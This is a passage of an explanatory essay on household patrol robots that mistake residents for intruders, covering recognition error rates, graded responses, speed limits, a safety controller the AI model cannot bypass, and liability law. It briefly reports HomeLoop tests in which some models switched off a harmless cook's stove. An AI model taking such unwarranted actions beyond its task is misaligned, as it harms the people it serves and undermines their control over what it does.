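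The vote was right on 84.3% of the remaining clips. When the researchers set aside 5% at random instead, it was right on 81.6%. The 2.7 points gained by measuring uncertainty imply that the models would have got about seven in ten of the clips rejected as uncertain wrong. An earlier method without the vote scored 76.6%, so voting probably helped more than abstaining did. On the 91 clips that people had found ambiguous, accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 61.8% for random rejection.

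ALARM's published scores imply that it still wrongly flagged about 23% of the normal clips it judged. If that rate held for the imaginary hall camera, 21 of its 91 false alarms a year would remain after the review. The models were versions of Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Current ones would probably do better, but the tested models did not have to identify anyone.

Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal mistakes they all make. For example, a prompt that calls the nurse "unfamiliar" could mislead all five models without raising the uncertainty score.

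Somebody also has to judge the doubtful cases. Sending the owner 5% of all sightings would mean 912 questions a year, while sending only 5% of the alarms would mean about five, a much more reasonable number.

### Asking the person in the hall

When a robot is unsure, the person in view often knows the answer. In 2023, Ren and colleagues introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes several next actions, conformal prediction removes the implausible ones, and the robot asks a person if more than one is left. For example, if a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, it can ask which one the person means.

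Asking people who they are is less reliable than asking them about bowls, because an intruder has a reason to lie. *Cognitive architecture aided by working-memory for self-supervised multi-modal humans recognition* suggests that a robot could ask for a user's name again when its software's result is unreliable. That makes sense in the game the robot was playing, because nobody gained anything by giving a false name. But an intruder in a dark hall could give a resident's name, so the answer would show only that the person had heard of someone who lives there.

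| What the robot asks for | What a right answer shows | Who else could give it |
|---|---|---|
| A name | The person knows of a resident | Almost anyone |
| A code | Someone gave them the code, or they found it out | Former residents and past guests |
| An agreed gesture | The same as a code, but without speech | Anyone who has seen it |
| A reply on an enrolled phone | The phone is in the hands of someone who can unlock it | Someone who knows the phone's passcode |

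A code is the most practical of these for a home. A stranger guessing at random has a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting a four-digit code right in three tries.

A wrong answer, or none, is much weaker evidence of an intruder than a right answer is of a resident. Suppose 95% of burglars would fail to answer, and so would 10% of residents, because they are wearing headphones, half asleep or annoyed. Silence would multiply the odds of an intruder by 9.5. For the camera whose alarms are real 1 time in 9,150, that raises the chance to about 1 in 960, so nearly everyone who doesn't answer is a resident.

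Some residents will fail the robot's check much more often than others. Small children may forget a code or be too frightened by the robot's questions to say it. A person with dementia may not remember the code or understand why the robot is asking for it, and may be up at night more than the rest of the family. For deaf residents, the robot also needs to flash a light and show the question on a screen. Many of them could answer with a gesture, but not someone whose hands are full or who can't raise an arm.

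A household average can hide a resident who rarely answers the robot. Suppose a household has 91 unrecognised sightings a year, 30 of them of a grandfather with dementia. He answers the robot's question one time in five, and the others answer 19 times in 20. Having the robot ask cuts the unresolved cases from 91 to 27, but 24 of those 27 are his. For him, the robot should send the question to another resident's phone, though a relative who gets the same question repeatedly may start approving it without looking at the picture.

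Someone who is asleep, has fainted or has had a stroke can't answer the robot. Waking a sleeping person to ask who they are would itself be a false alarm. If the robot finds someone on the bathroom floor who doesn't reply, that person is most likely a resident who needs help.

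## Limiting what a robot may do to a person it suspects

A robot will sometimes fail to recognise someone who lives with it, however many cues and questions it uses, so its maker should choose responses that do little harm when the robot is wrong. One check is to imagine each response happening to the nurse on the night the software fails to recognise her in her mask. She would be annoyed at most if the robot turned on the hall light, but she could lose an eye if it fired a paintball. Leaving out the gun would prevent that injury, which better recognition would only make rarer.

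The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), puts remedies in the same order. A maker must first eliminate hazards or, where that is impossible, minimise the risks by design. It must then add protective measures against the risks that remain, and finally warn users. For a patrol robot, that means leaving out the gun before trying to train the software not to shoot residents, and using the manual to tell residents to take off their masks in the hall only as a last resort.

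### Seven responses and the evidence for each

One possible list of responses, from the mildest to the most harmful, runs as follows.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Effect on a resident | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look again from a distance | Someone is in view | Hardly any | Yes, by deleting the pictures |
| Light the room | The first view was poor | Annoys her | Yes |
| Ask who is there | A better view has not settled it | May startle her or wake a child | Mostly |
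| Notify another resident | She gives no answer, or a wrong one | Her picture goes to someone's phone | Mostly, if the correction reaches everyone who got the alert |
| Call for help | A sign of danger, such as a weapon or a scream, or a resident's decision after seeing the video | Guards or police arrive, perhaps armed | Only in part |
| Block her way | No evidence about identity is enough | May trap her with a fire or an attacker | No, if she needed to get out |
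| Push, grip or shoot | No evidence about identity is enough | A fall, a bruise or a lost eye | Often not |

The milder responses also give the robot evidence of who the person is. Turning on a lamp gives the camera a better picture, and asking a question gives the person a chance to answer, whereas pushing someone reveals almost nothing.

The robot should move down the list only when it has new evidence. Another 30 seconds without a match is not new evidence if the same mask still covers the person's face.

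When the nurse comes in at eleven, the robot's best score for her is 0.52, and it labels her "not sure". It stays three metres away, beside the wall, and turns on the hall lamp. Her mask and cap still hide her face, so the robot shows a question on its screen. She could pull down the mask or enter her code, but she is tired and walks past the robot into the kitchen.

The robot doesn't follow her. It sends her husband a picture with a note that a person in a mask came in with a key at 11.02. He recognises her coat and dismisses the alert. If he is asleep, the robot does nothing more, because nobody has broken in, threatened anyone or cried out.

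The drawback is that the robot would treat a burglar with a stolen key just as gently, and the burglar might steal a laptop. In return, the nurse suffers nothing worse than a bright light and a question she ignores.

The steps also make the notifications more believable. If a better view lets the imaginary camera recognise the resident in half of its 91 unrecognised sightings a year, and residents answer the question in nine out of ten of the rest, the household gets four or five notifications a year about its own members. If nearly all burglars fail both checks, about 1 notification in 480 is about an actual burglar. That is roughly 0.2%, slightly above the 0.1% needed to send a notification under the cost-based rule.

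### What the second look has to show

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord may be caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. If the robot can't see where the cord runs, it should look from another side or ask the user. If it still can't tell, it should leave the lamp alone or move only in a way that would be safe whether or not the cord is caught.

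A robot that finds someone in the hall may not know whether the person is a resident or a burglar. Keeping its distance and sending a picture is acceptable in either case, but pushing the person is acceptable, at most, if they are a burglar.

A rule that requires the robot to take a picture before it acts must also specify what the picture has to show. In the HomeLoop tests, some models took a picture first and still switched off a harmless cook's stove. Before the robot can call for help, for instance, its software might have to record a particular sign of danger that a person can check afterwards.

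The robot also has to remember what it has learned and about whom. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot interrupted while rinsing paint out of a cloth. A task record marked "cleaned" doesn't prove the cloth is clean, so the robot should check that same cloth before letting it near a pale chair.

When the husband dismisses an alert by identifying the nurse, the robot should attach his answer to the person it has been tracking, so that it doesn't question her again when she leaves the kitchen without her coat. If she goes out of view and someone else walks in through the back door, the robot should not apply his answer to the newcomer.

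### Asking a person before doing anything serious

A robot should get a person's approval before it calls the police, because someone watching live video may notice the key and the kettle. But this protects a resident only if rejecting the alarm reliably stops the response, which it failed to do in Baltimore County.

People also make mistakes when they confirm alarms. If the owner of the imaginary camera wrongly approved 1 in 100 of its 91 false alarms a year, there would be nearly one wrong approval a year. That would hardly matter if approval turned on a lamp, but if it fired a gun, someone in the household would be shot about once a year.

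The wording of the robot's request can make such mistakes more likely. An owner who reads "stranger in the hall" may be inclined to agree, while "face covered, identity unknown" describes what the robot has found. The European Union tells makers of machines with self-learning behaviour to have them communicate, where relevant, what they are going to do and why, in a way operators can understand.

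If nobody replies, the robot should keep to its mildest responses, or pass the video to a monitoring company when there are signs of a break-in. The Machinery Regulation also requires that a lost connection not create a hazard. A device that fires on its own when the internet fails, as PaintCam Eve's maker proposed, would create one.

The person who answers the robot's alerts by phone may also be dangerous. A violent husband could deliberately lie to the robot that his wife is an intruder. If the robot can use force once somebody confirms an intruder, he could use it to hurt her from another city. He would gain little from the lie if the robot could only turn on lights and send messages.

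### Slowing down near everyone

Limits on speed and force protect a resident whether or not the robot recognises her. The energy in a collision depends on the robot's mass and speed:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

The humanoid NEO weighs 30 kg and has a listed top speed of 6.2 metres a second. At that speed it carries about 577 joules, as much as if it had fallen from two metres. At half a metre a second it carries less than 4 joules. Speed also determines how far the robot travels before it stops:

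stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

A robot that takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared would need almost 11 metres to stop from 6.2 metres a second, but only 16 centimetres from half a metre a second. The reaction time and braking rate are invented for illustration.

A robot's speed limit near people has to be the same for everyone. If a maker let the robot move faster near strangers, a resident it failed to recognise would lose the protection of the lower limit. To apply a single limit, the robot only has to detect that a person is near, which software can usually do even when a mask hides the face.

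A slow robot can still injure someone by gripping too hard or causing a fall on the stairs. A household robot needs enough strength to carry shopping, so its maker has to set a separate limit on the force it uses on people.

### A controller that the AI model cannot overrule

A maker cannot rely only on writing "never touch anyone" in the instructions it gives the robot's AI model. Tsai and colleagues explain that in models that turn pictures and instructions into movements, such a sentence is just more text, with no protected authority over what the robot does. The model might misread it or let a later request outweigh it.

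A stronger design puts a separate safety controller between the model and the motors. The model proposes a movement, and the controller passes it on, slows it down or replaces it. The controller can be a short program with fixed limits. With the same invented braking figures and a margin of 30 centimetres, it could allow only speeds for which

speed × 0.2 + speed² / 4 ≤ distance to the nearest person − 0.3

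| Distance to the nearest person | Highest speed towards them |
|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.9 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.3 m or less | 0 |

These limits assume that the person is standing still, so they would have to be lower for someone walking towards the robot. The formula includes the person's distance but not their identity, so mistaking the nurse for a burglar can't make the robot approach her any faster, however high the model's confidence.

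The controller can also react much sooner than the vision-language model, because a simple distance check can run many times a second and the model may need several seconds to judge a scene.

The arrangement works only if every command to the motors goes through the controller. Tsai and colleagues explicitly require this. The parts of the robot that carry out tasks may fail, but they must not be able to bypass the safety mechanism. Under related rules in the Machinery Regulation, neither the machine's learning nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, and a self-learning machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. The robot's settings therefore shouldn't let an owner switch off the speed limit for strangers.

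A controller can correctly enforce a limit that is itself wrong. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot whose software worked out safety rules from camera images. The remaining failures occurred because the software misunderstood the situation or put a boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary. If the controller and the AI model rely on the same camera, both can fail when a person is missed. A separate distance sensor would reduce that risk, though a glass door or a thick coat might still cause it to give a wrong reading.

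### When stopping is dangerous

Even stopping, the obvious fallback for a robot in doubt, can hurt someone. Tsai and colleagues point out that a sudden halt may spill a hot drink, and that a robot that freezes mid-movement may lose its balance. They cite a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22 degrees and spilling it. When the software took the movement of the liquid into account, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the tilt fell to about 5 degrees. The gentler stop took slightly longer, so the robot would have had to start it earlier.

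A patrol robot that obeys an instruction to stop can similarly block a resident's only way out if it stops in a doorway. If the robot is 50 centimetres wide and the doorway is 80, she has 30 centimetres to squeeze through. Being blocked could kill her if the kitchen is on fire or someone is chasing her.

A better fallback is for the robot to back against a wall, away from doors and stairs, and put down anything it is carrying. The controller must therefore let the robot move away from people even when it can't move towards them. The battery may fail before the robot gets there, so the robot should be light enough, or have wheels that turn freely enough, for a frail resident to push it aside. Any door the system has locked should also always open from the inside.

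The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", but allows a maker to leave the stop out if it would not reduce the danger.

### The case against force

The case for never letting a home robot use force on a suspected intruder rests on four premises:

- The robot can't verify identity well enough.
- The injury may be permanent.
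- Milder responses give most of the protection.
- The robot has no life of its own to defend.

**Verifying identity.** Suppose a maker wants to show that its robot mistakes a resident for an intruder less than once in 10 million sightings. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is about e^(−np). By the usual 95% standard, a clean run rules out any error rate that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time:

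e^(−np) = 0.05

np = ln 20 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. An error rate below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million trials without a single error.

At 50 sightings a day each, about 1,650 homes would provide 30 million sightings in a year, which a large company could arrange. Passing the test is much harder. Software that made one error in 20 million sightings, half the target rate, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30 million without an error. In NIST's border tests, the best result for masked travellers was a failure rate of 0.6%, which is 60,000 times the target rate.

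The trials would also not be independent, because the robots would see the same people repeatedly. If those 1,650 homes contained 5,000 people, a run with no errors would show, by the same rule, only that fewer than about 1 person in 1,700 has a face or a habit, such as wearing a cap and mask, that regularly causes the software to fail. Someone would also have to confirm who was there each time, and the maker would need new evidence whenever an update changed the recognition model.

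Even one error in 10 million might be too many. Robots in a million homes would see residents about 18 billion times a year, so if they used force after every error, they would use it on residents about 1,825 times. At the official US burglary rate, they would also confront about 10,000 burglars, so roughly 15% of the people they used force on would be residents. Reducing that share to 5% would require an error rate of about 1 in 35 million, and demonstrating that rate would take more than 100 million trials without an error.

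Even a robot that made no recognition errors would attack welcome visitors, such as a carer who had never enrolled, if it used force on everyone it could not match.

A robot that uses force on a resident it mistakes for an intruder can cause a permanent injury, such as the loss of an eye, whereas a false notification can be put right with an apology. The European Union's criteria for deciding which kinds of machine need stricter checks include how far an injury is reversible when assessing its severity. A soft push probably rarely injures healthy adults, but the robot may be pushing someone who is 85 or standing at the top of the stairs.

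The premise that milder responses work has the least evidence behind it, because patrol robots are too rare for anyone to have counted how many burglars leave when one speaks to them. But the argument can still hold if milder responses prevent only a small part of the loss. In the earlier example, hurting a resident was 20 times as bad as missing a burglary, so force required a 95% probability that the person was an intruder. If lights, a voice and a call for help prevent some of the loss, the benefit of force is only the additional loss it prevents, so the required probability is higher.

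| Loss prevented by milder responses | Loss prevented with force | Extra loss that force prevents | Probability needed for force |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 100% | 95.2% |
| 30% | 95% | 65% | 96.9% |
| 80% | 95% | 15% | 99.3% |

Milder responses therefore raise the standard for using force even when they work poorly. If they had no effect, the standard would still be higher than a home robot can meet.

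The law makes allowances for a frightened householder partly because that person may die if they hesitate. A robot has no life to defend, so it can wait for a better view of the person it suspects. If an intruder smashes it in the meantime, the owner loses only an appliance. This argument rules out only self-defense as a justification for force, since people may also use force to defend somebody else.

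Together, the premises support a narrow rule that a home robot should not use force on a person because it takes them for an intruder. They do not rule out force used for other reasons, such as catching a resident as she falls.

### The shotgun in the farmhouse

An owner may object that a robot is simply a tool for exercising the right to self-defense. American courts dealt with a similar argument about spring-gun traps like the one Don Ceballos set in his garage. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) compares these traps to security robots.

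The Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971) concerned a shotgun trap in an empty farmhouse. Edward and Bertha Briney owned the house, which people had been breaking into for ten years. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and wired its trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it towards the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They put up no warning about the gun.

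A month later Marvin Katko, a petrol-station attendant, broke in to look for old bottles and jars. He opened the bedroom door, and the shot tore away much of his lower leg. He spent 40 days in hospital and was left with a permanent deformity. Although he had pleaded guilty to theft, a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court upheld the verdict.

The court reasoned that human life and limb matter more than property. It quoted a standard summary of American law, under which an owner may not do through a mechanical device what he could not lawfully do in person. A warning doesn't change this, so a spoken countdown would not entitle an owner to inflict serious injury on a harmless trespasser.

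Part of the decision favours the objector. The Supreme Court of Iowa approved the trial judge's instruction that a spring gun could be justified against someone committing a violent felony or endangering human life. It also stressed that the case did not concern a man's right to protect his home and family, because the Brineys lived several miles from the house. An owner whose robot shot an armed attacker in an occupied house could try to rely on both points, though the California court in the Ceballos case refused to excuse a trap gun on such grounds.

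The rule also concerns force likely to kill or seriously injure. An owner may use reasonable force against a trespasser, and a court might accept a shove from a robot as reasonable. Larson, one of the Iowa judges, dissented because he thought a jury should decide whether the Brineys had only wanted to frighten intruders, as they testified. The owner of a paintball robot would probably also claim that they only wanted to frighten intruders.

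So the owner's right may well cover some force against a real burglar, but the robot can still mistake someone else for one. Among the earlier cases the court listed, one spring gun killed a policeman who opened the unlocked front door of a shoe-repair shop, and another killed a boy at a chili stand. A robot can look before it fires, which makes it far more selective than a tripwire. But the Brineys' gun guarded one door in an empty house, while a home robot meets the family dozens of times a day and so has many more chances to make a mistake.

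An owner who is at home keeps the right of self-defence whatever the robot does. The robot can help her defend herself or get out of the house by waking her, lighting the stairs and showing her who is in the kitchen.

### An assault in the kitchen

A harder objection concerns an attack that has already begun. If a man is strangling a resident, the police are ten minutes away, and the robot is strong enough to pull him off, milder responses may not save her. Whether the robot recognizes him matters little, because he must be stopped whoever he is.

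The robot would still have to tell an assault from brothers wrestling, a parent carrying off a screaming toddler, or someone giving chest compressions. As an invented example, suppose a robot sees rough or close contact five times a day and mistakes one scene in 1,000 for an attack. It would make nearly two such mistakes a year. If one home in 100 has a serious assault in front of the robot each year, only about 1 in 180 of the attacks it reports would be real. Judging what people do therefore has its own base-rate problem, because assaults are so rare compared with harmless contact that even a low error rate makes most reports false.

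Even in a real fight, the robot might restrain the wrong person. A woman who has just hit her attacker with a pan may look like the aggressor for a few seconds, and a robot that grabbed her would help the attacker.

A robot can still do a lot without touching anyone. It can sound a siren, turn on every light, unlock the doors, call emergency services and send them live video. These actions are worth taking on much weaker evidence than physical contact would require, because a siren does little harm to a family that was only wrestling.

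Sometimes that won't be enough, and someone will die whom a stronger response might have saved. Anyone who adopts the rule against force has to accept this. An exception could let an emergency operator watch the video and order the robot to step in. This would meet many of the objections, since a person would be judging an attack they could see. But the robot would then need the strength and software to overpower an adult, and that capability would be in the house every day, where a hacker, a faulty update or a violent owner could trigger it. With so few such robots in homes, nobody can estimate well whether the exception would save more people than it harmed.

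### Standards and laws in December 2026

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO 13482, safety of personal care robots | 2014 edition still current in June 2026; revision awaiting approval |
| ISO 21448, hazards without a fault | Published in 2022 for road vehicles |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
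| Extra EU requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 |

Standards from ISO, the international standards body, are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The one closest to home robots is ISO 13482, which Tsai and colleagues describe as covering hazards to people and, where relevant, to pets and property, under intended or reasonably foreseeable use. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the new edition will extend to service robots in homes and businesses and consider the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 and had not published it by June 2026.

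ISO 21448 deals with hazards closer to the nurse's case, which arise although nothing has broken, because a system's design can't cope with a situation such as glare or an unusual object on the road. When a mask lowers the nurse's score, the camera and software are working as their makers intended. The standard doesn't require robot makers to follow its method, but one that did would list conditions that trigger failures, such as masks, dark halls and dressing gowns. It would test the robot in them, search for others, and restrict what the robot may do where the remaining risk was too high.

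The Machinery Regulation will be binding, but it may not apply to every home robot. It excludes weapons, as well as household appliances that fall under certain other EU laws on electrical and radio equipment. A maker might argue that its patrol robot is a household appliance, or that its armed camera is a weapon. The devices that most need limits on force could therefore fall outside the regulation, though other laws would still apply to them.

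The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires makers of the machines it covers to prevent dangerous contact and to take account of psychological stress from interacting with the machine. It also requires an outside body to assess self-learning safety components. These probably include learned software that detects people so that the robot avoids hitting them. Face recognition that only decides whom to report might not count, because it serves security rather than machine safety.

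The European Union decided in July 2026 to write the requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation instead of applying them directly through its AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. The change is meant to avoid checking the same machine under two laws. The European Commission still has to draft the requirements, so their effect on home robots is not yet clear.

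Liability law comes in after somebody has been hurt. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect". Several of its provisions bear on a resident whom a robot has injured by mistake:

- Software counts as a product, and courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.
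- Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. A resident who developed an anxiety disorder after a robot repeatedly cornered her could claim, but one who was only frightened or embarrassed could not.
- A maker that still controls the software can be liable for a missing safety update.
- A contract can't remove the maker's liability to the injured person, so a disclaimer about inaccurate alerts, like the one in Astro's terms, would not defeat her claim.
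- If her husband chose the setting that sent the robot after strangers, his choice does not reduce what a maker owes her for a defective product.

A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to use if a robot failed to recognise a resident wearing a face mask, since NIST published failure rates for face recognition on masked faces in 2020.

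A burglar could also bring a claim, because the directive protects anyone injured by a defective product, but a court may reduce or refuse compensation if he was partly at fault. Courts may treat a security product as defective if it fails to prevent damage, which could tempt makers to have their robots react more strongly. But the directive covers injury and damaged property and does not list theft, so a maker probably faces a greater risk of liability if its robot injures a resident than if it misses a burglar.

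The directive takes effect through national laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from the summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting theirs, while five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany has since adopted its law, which takes effect on 9 December according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

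German courts will then be able to order a maker to hand over relevant evidence once the injured person has shown that the claim is plausible. If a robot had knocked down a resident, the evidence could include the match scores, the video and the commands sent to the motors. If the maker refused, the court would presume that the robot was defective unless the maker proved otherwise.
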